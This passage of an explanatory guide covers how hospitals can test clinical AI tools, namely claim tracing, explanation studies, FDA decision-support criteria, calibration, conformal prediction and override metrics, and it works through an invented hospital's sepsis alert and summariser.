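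Feature evidence is the easiest to misread. A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most affected the output. A coloured patch over the lower left lung shows a doctor where to look, but not whether the shadow there is pneumonia or fluid. Written explanations can be even less directly connected to how a model reached its output. In the skin study described below, one model made the diagnosis and a language model then wrote reasons for it, which did not record how the first model had reached it.

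A doctor can use performance studies to judge how much trust an output deserves before she has looked at the patient. A separate test is whether she also sees the system's confidence and its published limits.

### Tracing each claim to its source

For a summary or a chatbot's answer, a hospital can test the cited evidence directly.

1. Take a random sample of outputs from ordinary shifts, nights included. Twenty summaries will do for a start.
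2. Split each one into single claims. "Type 2 diabetes, on metformin since 2019" contains three: the diagnosis, the drug and the date.
3. Give the claims to a clinician who has an ordinary ward login, and time each one.
4. For each claim, the clinician records whether the system gave a source, whether it opened at the right passage, and whether the passage supports the claim fully, partly or not at all, or contradicts it.
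5. A second clinician repeats a quarter of the claims without seeing the first set of marks, because people disagree about "partly".

The ordinary login matters because an auditor with full access may be able to open letters from another hospital that a ward doctor can't.

Chatbots that cite guidelines and journal articles need more careful checking, because a published reference can fail in more ways than a link into the patient's own chart. The article may not exist, it may concern children when the patient is 71, or it may report a possible benefit that the chatbot presents as definite. Counting working links would miss the last two errors, which are probably more dangerous than a dead link because a doctor who sees a relevant title is likely to read no further.

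Suppose the invented hospital traces 240 claims from 20 summaries and finds none that the record contradicts. When a sample of *n* claims contains no errors, a rough upper limit for the true error rate, at 95% confidence, is 3/*n*, which here is 3/240, or 1.25%. The summariser writes 480 claims a day, so the record could still contradict up to six of them every day. To lower that limit to one a day, the hospital would have to trace 1,440 claims without finding an error. The formula also treats claims as independent, which makes the limit too low, because a summariser that mixes up two patients will get most of a page wrong at once.

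#### What the checking costs

The 480 claims come from 40 summaries a day with 12 claims each. If a doctor needs 20 seconds to open a source and read it, checking everything takes

40 × 12 × 20 seconds = 9,600 seconds = 2 hours 40 minutes

or four minutes per summary. Whether that is worth paying depends on what the summary saved. Suppose a doctor needs six minutes to read the recent notes herself and one minute to read the half page. The summary saves her five minutes, and full checking takes back four. For the sake of the remaining minute she still runs the risk of an omission, so she might as well read the notes.

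Twenty seconds is also optimistic, since it assumes each link opens at the right sentence. If each link instead opens a fourteen-page scanned letter, and finding the line takes 90 seconds, checking the same 480 claims takes twelve hours.

No ward will have its doctors open every link. The vendor can still say truthfully that every claim is traceable, while the hospital's logs show doctors opening perhaps five links a day. This kind of access fails the test because a wrong sentence affects the patient just as it would if there were no link. It may even leave the doctor worse off, because after an error somebody will point out that the source was one click away, although the hospital never gave her time to open it.

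A more realistic standard is that a doctor on an ordinary shift can check the claims her decision depends on before she has to make it. The hospital should write down the time limit for checking before it runs the test, or it will be tempted to call whatever it finds acceptable. For a first antibiotic, the claims might be about allergies and past infections. Checking two claims for each of 40 patients, at 20 seconds a claim, would take just under 27 minutes a day across the whole hospital. Software can reduce this time by showing the source's date beside each claim, so the doctor sees the most useful fact without opening the source.

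Clinicians seem to want AI recommendations to come with evidence. Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, interviewed seven intensive care doctors and nurses at a hospital in Bristol. They wanted the evidence arranged in layers and wanted using it to take as little mental effort as possible. The group included no consultants, and what clinicians ask for in an interview may differ from what they open on a shift.

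### Video that clinicians could judge for themselves

A Norwegian team ran into that problem when it built a system to estimate an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a lifelong disorder of movement, from a three-minute video. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, followed the developers and three hospital clinicians for 18 months. The clinicians judge risk by watching a child move, and much of their skill is intuition they can't easily put into words. They can usually make a confident diagnosis only when the child is between one and two years old. The developers asked the clinicians what explanation they would need before trusting the software, but got no useful answer. So they showed the clinicians only a percentage and waited for questions.

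For the first infant, the system put the risk at 1%, and the clinicians agreed and shrugged. It gave the second infant 1% too, but the clinicians had noticed some slightly worrying signs. One of them, whom the paper calls Hanne, asked whether she could see what the model had detected in the video. Around then, the developers also watched the three clinicians settle a disagreement about a child by replaying the same ten seconds until they all saw the sign. The developers then built a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second window.

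The third infant's graph stayed low until the last half minute. Hanne and a colleague replayed that stretch and saw a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means nothing by itself. The graph showed only when the risk rose, so they had to guess that the model had reacted to the fist. That guess was still enough for them to decide not to worry about the rise.

The system and the clinicians had a real disagreement about the eighth infant. The system put the risk at 76%, and the clinicians thought it was low. Hanne first wondered what she had missed. She watched the video again and formally scored the child's movements, and the score was rather poor. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to monitor the child more closely.

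The developers had expected to need technical explanations of the model, and one of their specialists in such methods was surprised that nobody asked for them. Clinicians used the graph because it led them to material they already knew how to judge. It was also quick to use, since they only had to replay five seconds of video.

Sporsem and colleagues connect this to *evaluative AI*, a proposal by the computer scientist Tim Miller. In Miller's scheme, software offers evidence for and against several possibilities and leaves the choice to the person, instead of recommending one answer and defending it. Sporsem and colleagues say this demands more effort from the user and works poorly for fast decisions, so it suits a clinic that can replay a video better than a doctor treating a septic patient.

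The case covers only nine infants in one clinic. The developers could reveal a prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment, so the clinicians always had their own view to compare it with. The study also measured trust, and by that measure clinicians who came to trust a bad model would count as a success too. The paper doesn't report whether the eighth infant turned out to have cerebral palsy. Finding out whether access to the evidence protects patients requires a study in which the system is sometimes wrong and the researchers know when.

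### Explanations tested on wrong answers

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports such a study with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They judged two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see the predictions with heatmaps explaining them, and 231 to see the predictions alone.

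| What clinicians saw | Change from the 73.0% baseline, in points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased models, the heatmaps recovered 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2), so a modest benefit is possible. Even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave about four points of harm.

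*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan news article by Malcom and Smith, reports that one of the biased models predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. Catching this error took more than Hanne's check, which only required looking at a baby's fist. A doctor had to notice that the coloured patch lay over bone, work out that the model was treating thin bones as a sign of age, and then reject its prediction.

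A newer experiment compared more kinds of explanation. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, an earlier version of an article that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. They gave 623 members of the public 12 photographs each and asked whether the mark was melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or an ordinary mole. The system was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two. Each person saw one of four displays: a bare prediction with the model's confidence, a heatmap, example images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model.

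With the system's help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the change for each display, in percentage points.

| Display | All photographs | System right | System wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare prediction | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Example images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Each step down the table brings a larger gain when the system is right and a larger loss when it is wrong. The written explanations did better overall because the system was right five times out of six. If *p* is the share of cases it gets right, the expected change is 13.4*p* − 21.1(1 − *p*) with a written explanation and 8.6*p* − 14.6(1 − *p*) with a bare prediction. The two are equal when *p* is about 0.58, and below roughly 0.61 the written explanations would leave people worse off than no help. This assumes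 that people would respond to a less accurate system in the same way, which they might not. Still, the figures suggest that the explanations made people follow the system more and did little to help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

The wrong explanations were seldom invented. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations often relied on features that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the system mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and its explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. Uneven shape is a recognised warning sign, and this mole did look abnormal. Claim tracing would have trouble with such a statement, because it is more or less true even though the conclusion is false.

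#### How far expertise helps

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on the harder task of naming the skin condition. Without help, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time, and the system raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with predictions alone and 17.7 with written explanations. Zewe reported in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. That may be true, but the 8-point difference could easily be due to chance, as Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) more carefully noted.

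When the system was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed with any of the displays. The researchers interpret this as resilience. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his own department, Columbia DBMI, Xu explains that an expert can check an explanation against what she already knows, while a less experienced person may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

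That is plausible, and it fits what happened with the infants. But the physicians were right only about one time in nine, so their accuracy could hardly fall. A doctor who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the system's different wrong diagnosis would score zero both times, and the score would not show that the system had influenced her. To separate the effect of expertise from the difficulty of the task, the team gave the same cases to 320 medical students. A somewhat larger share of the students than of the physicians were right only when the system was right. This supports the idea that experience helps, but it doesn't show that the physicians were safe from the system's errors.

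The order of events also mattered. Among physicians who got written explanations, the share who were right only when the system was right was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the system's answer before giving their own. That figure is rough because the 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions, with about 19 in each. Final accuracy was similar in both orders. The result is still a warning for the invented hospital, where the half page sits at the top of the chart and the doctor reads it first.

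Other studies differ in their findings. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) names both a benefit and a danger for doctors in its title. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* found that explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to patients with and without the disease, by 2.8 points over the same kind of help without explanations. Specialists who can judge the features an explanation names may well benefit from it. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects of such information on reliance and performance as mixed and inconsistent across studies.

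Sivaraman and colleagues suspect that researchers have focused too narrowly on whether an explanation makes people accept or reject a recommendation. They watched 25 physicians think aloud about treating difficult sepsis cases with eight kinds of AI information on the screen, such as a patient's unusual features or what other doctors had done. Some of it helped the physicians resolve a contradiction or consider an alternative, which a count of accepted recommendations would not show. The physicians valued the information more when it added to what they already knew.

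Doctors' liking for an explanation is weak evidence that it works. A hospital can test it better on old cases in which the right answer is now known and the system was sometimes wrong. Half the doctors see the output with its explanation, half see only the output, and the hospital compares how many wrong outputs each group rejects. It should also count the correct outputs they reject, since an explanation that makes doctors suspicious of everything would otherwise look like a success.

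### The independent-review test in US law

In the United States, whether software is meant to let professionals check the basis for its recommendations can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, summarises. In outline, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a professional's decisions about care. Fourth, the maker must intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it. Software that doesn't meet all four criteria can still be sold, but it must meet the rules for devices.

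The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). A revision dated 6 January replaced the 2022 guidance, and the FDA replaced that revision with another on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency issued the first revision without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

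The FDA now more explicitly permits software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options, according to *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, a comparison of the 2022 and 2026 versions by the consultancy Hardian Health.

In 2022 the agency considered the urgency of a decision under the third criterion, on supporting professionals. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that urgency now falls under independent review, on the reasoning that a professional may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation when the decision is time-critical. The law firm thinks the practical effect is much the same, and notes that the agency still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical. A commentary in the National Law Review adds that the agency will consider how automated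 the software is, and that at least one passage of the guidance still ties urgency to the third criterion, perhaps by oversight.

The invented sepsis alert would probably fail the criterion because it calls for antibiotics within the hour and orders a blood test before the doctor has opened the chart. That seems right, for the same reason that 480 unread links fail the hospital's own test. The summariser is harder to judge because the criterion concerns the basis of a recommendation, and the half-page summary recommended nothing. The summary's influence came from an omission, and a doctor can't review the basis of missing text.

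#### What counts as the basis of a learned model's output

The criterion is easiest to apply to software that follows written rules. If a program suggests intensive care whenever blood pressure falls below one number and lactate rises above another, a doctor can read the rule and check the patient's results to see whether the program applied it properly. A learned model may combine hundreds of inputs in a calculation that nobody can follow this way.

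The agency's recommendations only partly deal with this. According to Frier Levitt, another law firm, the software or its labelling should state the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and explain in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. A further commentary in the National Law Review adds relevant information about the individual patient, including what is known and unknown. Of the four kinds of evidence, these items cover patient data and performance studies. A doctor could have all of this information and still not know why these inputs produced a risk of 60%.

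Whether that is enough depends on what "basis" means. On a strict reading, the doctor must be able to examine the steps that led to the output, and few learned models would allow this. On a looser reading, she needs enough information to reach her own conclusion and compare it with the software's, as Hanne did with the video. The looser reading is more practical, and research on explanations gives it some support, since the heatmaps in Jabbour and colleagues' study offered a view into the model but did little to stop errors. However, it works only for a doctor with the skill and time to form her own judgement. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the guidance never specifically mentions artificial intelligence, although the FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to promote innovation in that field. Developers therefore have to settle the question largely for themselves.

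The research also fits the law poorly. The studies by Jabbour, Xu and Sporsem and their colleagues all concern systems that analyse images or video. Software that analyses medical images fails the first criterion, so it remains a device no matter how much it lets a doctor review. The products that can be exempted through independent review work mainly with text and numbers, and results from X-rays and skin photographs may not apply to them.

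The wording also concerns what the maker intends, so a summariser with a link on every sentence could satisfy it even if the doctors on a particular ward have no time to open the links. A buyer should therefore ask the vendor how long a doctor takes to check the claims that matter and how often doctors reject the system's wrong outputs, and measure both on its own wards.

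## Checking whether uncertainty and limits are shown usefully

Doctors can't check every output, even when the evidence is one click away, so they have to choose which ones to check. They can choose better if the screen shows how likely an output is to be wrong and where the system tends to fail. The two products in the invented hospital give them little help, because the banner shows no percentage and the summary reads just as smoothly when it leaves out most of the record.

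### Matching the display to the uncertainty

Some uncertainty comes from missing information about the patient. Two people may have the same vital signs and blood results, but one develops sepsis while the other has a passing virus. Another test might tell them apart, but a bigger training set would not, because the model would still receive the same measurements for both.

An estimate can also be unreliable because the patient is unlike the people in the training data. If the developers fitted the sepsis model almost entirely to patients over 40, its estimate for a 25-year-old who gave birth yesterday is closer to a guess. The screen will still show a percentage, since the software can calculate one from any set of vital signs.

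Known limits, such as the summariser's six-month window, need no calculation. Whoever configured the product already knew about the window, and telling the doctor would have taken one line of text in the right place.

| Display | Invented example | What it can carry | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | "Risk of sepsis 60%" | Uncertainty about this patient | Whether the model has met patients like her |
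| Interval | "Risk 40% to 80%" | Thin training data, if the method measures it | Known limits |
| Prediction set | "Source: urine, abdomen or lungs" | Uncertainty about this patient | Which answer is right, and whether she is unusual |
| Abstention | "No estimate for this patient" | Either of the above, or a known limit | The reason, unless the screen gives it |
| Warning | "Covers the last six months of notes" | A known limit, or an unusual patient | How much the problem matters here |
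| Published model facts | "Not tested after childbirth" | Known limits | Anything about this patient |

Many uncertainty intervals are less informative than they appear. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Lindenmeyer and colleagues which found that a common family of neural networks represents uncertainty due to lack of knowledge poorly and so gives a false impression of confidence. A hospital can test the display by entering records that clearly do not belong, such as a child's record in a system built for adults, or an adult's record with half the blood results deleted. If the interval stays as narrow as it is for ordinary records, it does not reflect how unfamiliar the case is to the system.

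Clinicians seem to want information about a model's uncertainty and limits. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a qualitative study of chest X-ray diagnosis, found that experts cared less about full access to a model's workings than about why it flagged a finding, how certain its output was and where it was likely to fail.

### How many alerts are true

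Suppose the invented hospital checks its sepsis alert against its own records, using one score per patient, taken six hours after admission. About 2% of these patients develop sepsis over the next two days. The alert catches 85 of every 100 cases (85% sensitivity), compared with 95 in the vendor's study. It does not fire for 90 of every 100 patients without sepsis (90% specificity).

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
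| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 170 | 980 | 1,150 |
| No alert | 30 | 8,820 | 8,850 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 170 of the 1,150 alerts are true, or 14.8%. This share is the alert's positive predictive value:

true alerts ÷ all alerts = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

= (0.85 × 0.02) ÷ (0.85 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.148

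A doctor who has heard that the sepsis alert is "90% specific" may well think that a red banner is 90% likely to be right. The actual chance is much lower because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 49 to 1, and the alert wrongly flags a tenth of that much larger group.

| Change, with everything else as before | Share of alerts that are true |
| --- | --- |
| None | 14.8% |
| Sensitivity rises to 95% | 16.2% |
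| Specificity rises to 95% | 25.8% |
| Prevalence is 10%, as it might be in a sicker unit | 48.6% |

The vendor's higher sensitivity would hardly have raised the share of alerts that are true. Moving the same software to a unit with sicker patients more than triples that share, so a figure from another hospital is a poor guide to this one.

A buyer should also ask whether the vendor counted patients or scores, because the real alert runs every hour. If each hourly score had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, 92% of patients without sepsis would set off at least one alert within a day. The true figure would be lower because successive scores resemble each other.

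The banner could read "about 1 in 7 patients with this alert have sepsis". That risk clearly justifies going to the bedside, but it is too low to stop considering other causes. For a single patient, having no banner is fairly reassuring, since only 0.3% of patients without one develop sepsis, but those patients still account for 30 of the 200 sepsis cases.

### Checking calibration on local patients

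A single figure for all alerts still doesn't distinguish a patient with a 25% risk of sepsis from one with a 90% risk. The model's percentages for each patient would, provided they are calibrated, meaning that about 60 of every 100 patients given a 60% risk develop sepsis. The hospital can check this with records it already has.

1. Take every patient over several months, including those who set off no alert, and use the score from one fixed time. Picking each patient's highest score would make the model look more overconfident than it is.
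2. Have clinicians decide who developed sepsis without seeing the scores.
3. Group the patients by estimated risk, and compare the average estimate in each group with the share who developed sepsis.
4. Repeat the comparison by ward, age and any other group the hospital has reason to worry about, and again after each software update.

For the 10,000 invented patients, the result might look like this.

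| Estimated risk | Patients | Average estimate | Cases of sepsis | Observed share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 20% (no alert) | 8,850 | 2% | 30 | 0.3% |
| 20% to 39% | 700 | 30% | 35 | 5% |
| 40% to 69% | 300 | 55% | 60 | 20% |
| 70% or more | 150 | 80% | 75 | 50% |

The estimates add up to 672 cases, but the hospital had 200. This can happen when developers fit a model to sicker patients than the ones it later scores. The ranking is still right, so the ward list may be sensible even though the percentages are not. The simplest fix is to replace the raw estimate with the observed share of patients who had sepsis, after confirming that share on a later set of patients. A doctor would then see "about half of patients with a score like this had sepsis here" for the top group and "about 1 in 20" for the lowest group that sets off the alert. With 150 patients in the top group, the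 true share could plausibly be from 42% to 58%, so displaying "50.0%" would be falsely precise.

Using the alert distorts the check because staff test flagged patients more and so find more sepsis among them. Staff also treat some of these patients early enough to prevent sepsis, which makes a correct estimate look too high. The hospital can avoid both problems by running the software for a few weeks before anyone sees its scores.

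A model can be well calibrated without being useful. In this hospital, a model that gave every patient a risk of 2% would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't show which patients were at higher risk.

### Prediction sets and what their guarantee covers

A single probability doesn't work well for questions with several possible answers. Suppose the hospital adds a third tool that identifies the likely source of an infection as lungs, urine, abdomen or skin. Conformal prediction turns such a model's probabilities into a short list that contains the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with any model, including a badly calibrated one.

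1. Set aside *n* past cases that the developers did not use to fit the model and whose true source is known. Here *n* is 99.
2. For each case *i*, calculate how badly the model did: *s*ᵢ = 1 − (the probability it gave to the true source). A case in which it gave the true source 0.7 scores 0.3.
3. Choose the error rate α that the hospital will accept, here 0.10. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and find the one in position *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here *k* = 100 × 0.9 = 90. Call the 90th score *q*, and suppose it is 0.85.
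4. For a new patient, list every source for which 1 − (the model's probability) is no more than *q*. With *q* at 0.85, that means every source to which the model gives at least 0.15.

If the model gives one patient probabilities of 0.80 for urine, 0.12 for lungs, 0.05 for abdomen and 0.03 for skin, her list contains only urine. If another patient gets 0.40 for urine, 0.32 for abdomen, 0.20 for lungs and 0.08 for skin, the list contains urine, abdomen and lungs. The doctor can see from the longer list that an antibiotic aimed at urine alone would be risky.

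The guarantee is

P(the true answer is on the new patient's list) ≥ 1 − α

It holds if the new patient is exchangeable with the 99 past ones, which roughly means that she comes from the same population and that the order of the cases carries no information. Her score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100 when added to the past scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, in which case her true source is on the list.

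The promised 90% coverage is an average over all patients. For example, 1,000 patients might include 900 who speak the language their doctors write in and 100 who need an interpreter and have sparser notes. If the list contains the true source for 830 of the 900 and 70 of the 100, it reaches exactly 90% overall, but it misses the true source for about 8% of the first group and 30% of the second. A doctor who reads "90% coverage" on the screen while treating a patient who needs an interpreter is misinformed, even though the figure is true on average.

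The hospital can run the four steps separately for each group, which gives each its own guarantee. To do this, it must identify the groups beforehand and have enough past cases in each. The 90% guarantee is an average across lists of all lengths, so lists with one item may be right less often. Doctors are likely to trust those lists most, so the hospital should count how often they are wrong. The guarantee also stops holding when the patients change, for instance when the hospital starts taking transfers from a cancer centre, so it can't be relied on for unfamiliar patients.

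### Confidence that a language model states

The summariser could print "confidence: 95%" beside each sentence, but that number would be produced differently from the sepsis score. A language model asked how sure it is generates the answer as more text, and nothing in that process ensures that sentences marked "95%" are right 95 times in 100. The wording of the request can also affect the answer.

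Yu and colleagues had a language model, Qwen 2.5, diagnose heart and circulatory disease from 6,689 old hospital records and give each diagnosis a confidence rating from 70% to 99%. It rated 4,243 diagnoses between 80% and 89%, 2,298 at 90% or more, and 148 below 80%. Because the scale starts at 70%, even the least certain diagnosis looks more likely than not. The model also graded the clarity of its own explanations, which the researchers acknowledge could introduce bias.

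*Governing Clinical AI Deployment* describes a similar scheme for deciding which outputs need human review, but takes confidence from a model's predicted probabilities. In its test on 1,000 intensive care records, confidence was the larger of the predicted probabilities of a long stay and a short stay. A hospital can check such a number against outcomes more directly, but it can still mislead when a condition is rare. If a model gave every patient a 2% risk of sepsis, its confidence that each patient was free of sepsis would be 98%.

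The hospital can check stated confidence by extending the claim tracing it already does. It groups the summariser's sentences by the confidence printed beside them and finds the share in each group that the record supports. If the record supports 82 of 100 sentences marked "95%", that label overstates confidence. If it also supports 82 of 100 marked "75%", the labels don't distinguish more reliable sentences from less reliable ones. The hospital should also run the same record several times with slightly different instructions to see whether the confidence figures change. It has to repeat these checks for each task, because a model's stated confidence may be accurate for drug names but far off for dates.

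### What clinicians do with displayed uncertainty

An accurate display of uncertainty may still fail to improve decisions. Many proposals have the software hide its least reliable predictions and leave those cases to the clinician. Researchers have often estimated the benefit by assuming that the clinician then decides as she would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*.

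Clinicians considered the same three causes of breathing failure as in the team's earlier experiment with biased models, and chose treatments. They worked through three cases without AI, then six with it. The researchers picked out 28 of the model's 135 predictions, and the model was right only 10% of the time on these 28. They randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see these predictions like any others and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" instead. The results below cover only these 28 predictions.

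| Diagnosis | No AI | Bad prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct overall | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Condition absent, but diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Condition present, but missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding the bad predictions brought accuracy almost back to its earlier level, but clinicians now made fewer false-positive diagnoses and missed more conditions that were present. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, which could be due to chance. Missed treatments rose by about 35% in relative terms, a statistically significant increase.

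Clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions. They also rated these cases as slightly harder with the AI than without it (1.27 compared with 1.17 on a four-point scale).

Whether to withhold a prediction depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Showing the message instead of the bad prediction led to 22 fewer false diagnoses per 100 patients without a condition, but 2 more missed diagnoses per 100 patients with it. If the two groups are the same size, withholding is better unless a missed case is more than about eleven times as bad as a false one. Compared with having no AI, the message led to 6 fewer false diagnoses and 7 more missed ones, so withholding is worse even if the two mistakes are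 equally bad. These calculations are rough and rest on uncertain estimates, but they are a reason for caution with sepsis, where a missed case can kill.

The experiment's design also favored the method. The researchers used the right answers, with a small built-in error rate, to choose which predictions to withhold, whereas real software has to choose without them. The clinicians took part through an online survey and had little practice with the message. A hospital could try wording such as "No estimate: too few similar patients. This does not mean low risk", and test it on old cases before relying on it. The invented hospital's current display is worse, because a patient with no score looks exactly like a patient with a low one.

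Showing a confidence figure with every prediction can also cause problems. Yu and colleagues cite a breast cancer study by Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) in which high confidence scores raised clinicians' trust but led them to rely on the system too much, which somewhat reduced accuracy. Low scores reduced trust and slowed decisions. The skin cancer experiment by Xu and colleagues had no group without the confidence figure, so its results can't show whether the figure helped or hurt.

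Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care staff at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta about when they would trust AI, which is easier than observing their decisions. Three-quarters said they would trust it for a stable ward patient, but only 44% for a critically ill one, the kind of patient a sepsis alert is meant to find. Forty-five agreed that understanding an output increases trust, and the same number agreed that relying too much on AI puts patients at risk. Both may be true, so showing that a display raises trust is not enough to show that it is useful.

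### The fall in overrides from 87% to 33%

Yu and colleagues' results look like strong evidence for showing the AI's confidence. According to the abstract, their framework reduced the override rate to 33.29%, and to 1.7% when the AI was at least 90% confident. The paper's body gives the starting rate as 87.64% and describes the change as a fall in clinicians' overrides.

No clinician overrode anything in this study. An "override" was the output of a formula that the researchers applied to the old records. It combined the model's stated confidence, the similarity between its diagnosis and the one the doctors had recorded, and the length of the answer. When the model rated its own explanation as clear, the formula was

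score = 0.50 × confidence + 0.30 × similarity + 0.20 × length

and any score below 0.55 counted as an override. The 87.64% came from earlier versions of the same procedure, before the researchers adjusted its settings. So the fall to 33.29% records how they tuned their own rule.

The 1.7% is close to circular, because confidence is the largest ingredient of the score. Take a diagnosis with the top confidence score of 1.0, a similarity of only 0.1 and the lower of the two possible length scores, 0.7. The total is 0.50 + 0.03 + 0.14 = 0.67, comfortably above the threshold. The rule would accept a diagnosis that barely resembled the recorded one, because the model was sure of it. (The text gives the count behind the 1.7% as 390 of 2,298, which would be 17%. The paper's totals imply about 40, which fits.)

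The formula also could not run at the bedside as it stands, because it needs the doctor's diagnosis as an input to calculate whether she should accept the computer's. The researchers call the work a proof of concept and plan to compare the rule with real physicians' overrides. *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* shows how much such rates depend on the settings. Its default settings let 76.5% of cases through without mandatory review, while other settings let through about 5%.

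Even with real clinicians, a vendor who reports only a fall in overrides is showing that doctors comply with the system more often, which leaves open whether their decisions have improved. Suppose the invented hospital's system gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong. Before a new confidence display is added, doctors override 300 recommendations, including 180 of the wrong ones. Afterwards they override 100, including 60 of the wrong ones. The override rate has fallen from 30% to 10%, and doctors reject 80 fewer correct recommendations, but they now accept 140 wrong ones instead of 20.

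### The 31 source attributes

Hospitals must receive a tool's known limits before anyone can show them on a screen. For about two years, US rules required many software developers to supply them. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for health record software. Most hospitals depend on it because Medicare's Promoting Interoperability Program requires them to use certified products. To keep their core certification, developers had to meet a new decision support standard by the end of 2024. ONC's guide to the standard, *Decision support interventions* (2024), lists 31 "source attributes" for predictive tools, a list people often compare to a food label or call a model card.

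| Group | Attributes | Example | May be "not available" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer and output | 4 | Whether the output is a prediction or a recommendation | 0 |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended patients and users | 0 |
| Cautions | 2 | Known risks and limitations | 0 |
| Development | 4 | Who was in the training data | 0 |
| Fairness process | 2 | How the developer tried to reduce bias | 0 |
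| Outside validation | 4 | Who tested the tool, and where | 4 |
| Performance | 5 | Validity in data from elsewhere | 3 |
| Maintenance | 4 | Validity in local data | 2 |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer corrects performance | 2 |

The last column matters most to a hospital. A developer could mark 11 of the 31 attributes as not available, including every item on external validation and on whether the tool works on the hospital's own data. The rule required "validity" without naming a measure, so a developer could report a sensitivity of 95% without disclosing that 85% of the alerts are false. It also required access only for "a limited set of identified users", so a doctor on a night shift could be left out.

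According to DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023), the ONC rule's definition of a predictive tool did not depend on how risky the tool was. Mondaq's *ONC final rule on health data technology and interoperability* gives sepsis prediction as an example and says language models used to support decisions would probably count too. But the duty to supply the information covered only tools that came as part of a certified product, as ONC's page *Decision support* explains. If the invented hospital had bought its summariser separately, nobody would have had to give it the list. If the summariser came with the record software, the six-month window belonged under known limitations.

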